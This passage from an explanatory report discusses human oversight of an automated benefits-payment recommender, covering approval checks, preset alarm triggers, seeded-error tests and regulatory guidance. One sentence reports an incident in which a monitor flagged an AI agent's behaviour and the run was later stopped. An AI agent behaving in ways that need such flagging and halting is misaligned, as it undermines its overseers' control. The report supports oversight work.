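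The rule that each approval can match only once also catches a program that uses the same approval twice. It doesn't detect approvals given by a script or by a person who didn't read what they were approving.

An alarm also has to reach someone who acts on it. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The company stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. The benefits office should record how long it takes to restore a payment after an alarm. If a faulty job stopped 3,000 payments, staff could not examine each one before recipients' rent was due, so a senior officer would need the power to restore them all at once.

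### Triggers fixed in advance

The office should decide beforehand which results require action and what the action will be, because a manager with a backlog can easily find a reason to ignore a bad result. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) applies this idea to payment fraud. Software may approve transactions automatically only if a cautious estimate of its error rate, based on recent audits, is below a preset limit. In one example from historical data, auditors found 85 errors in 6,643 checks, or 1.3%. The cautious estimate was 1.906%, below the 2% limit, so the rule allowed automatic approval. It did not allow automatic blocking, and the remaining transactions went to people.

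The benefits office could apply the same principle to its officers' review. The numbers below are illustrative:

| Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|
| One stopped payment without an approval or another recorded cause | Restore the payment the same day, disable the responsible program and search for other routes |
| Overrides fall below half the number of known errors | A second officer re-examines a sample of acceptances |
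| More than 5% of approvals fall below the minimum reading time | Reduce the number of claims per officer and check the screen |
| Influence rises by ten points between two tests | Require officers to record a view before they see the recommendation |
| Officers accept 6 or more of the last 60 seeded errors | Retrain officers, then repeat the test |
| Officers accept 15 or more of the last 60, or fail the repeated test | Withdraw the recommendations |
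| The last seeded-error result is more than a year old | Withdraw the recommendations until the office has tested again |

Every trigger will sometimes fire by chance. If officers' true rate of accepting seeded errors is 5%, they will still accept six or more out of 60, enough to fire the trigger, about 8% of the time. If their true rate is 20%, the trigger will fire about 99% of the time. An occasional needless training course is acceptable in exchange for catching the problem so reliably, but withdrawing the tool is more serious, so it has a higher threshold.

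For the retraining, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests practice on cases where the tool is known to be wrong. The effect of training, like any other change in behaviour, may not last. The same work cites research on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits, so the office has to keep measuring after a good result.

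No regulator has set numerical limits, so each institution still has to choose its own. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the lack of clear standards for effective oversight as a continuing problem. In May 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor published a self-assessment checklist for EU institutions, which it calls a tool for measuring the maturity of oversight (EDPS, 2026). According to the law firm DLA Piper, the checklist covers logs, performance indicators, analysis of failures and operators' authority to suspend the system.

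A trigger can also have legal consequences. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the British regulator's view at the time that decisions may effectively count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. Once the seeded-error trigger fires, the office should stop calling the tool advisory until a new test supports that description.

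Someone other than the operations manager should have the authority to withdraw the recommendations, because that manager answers for the backlog a withdrawal would cause. Officers would then have to work from the files alone, and the office should try this for a day before it has to do it for a month.
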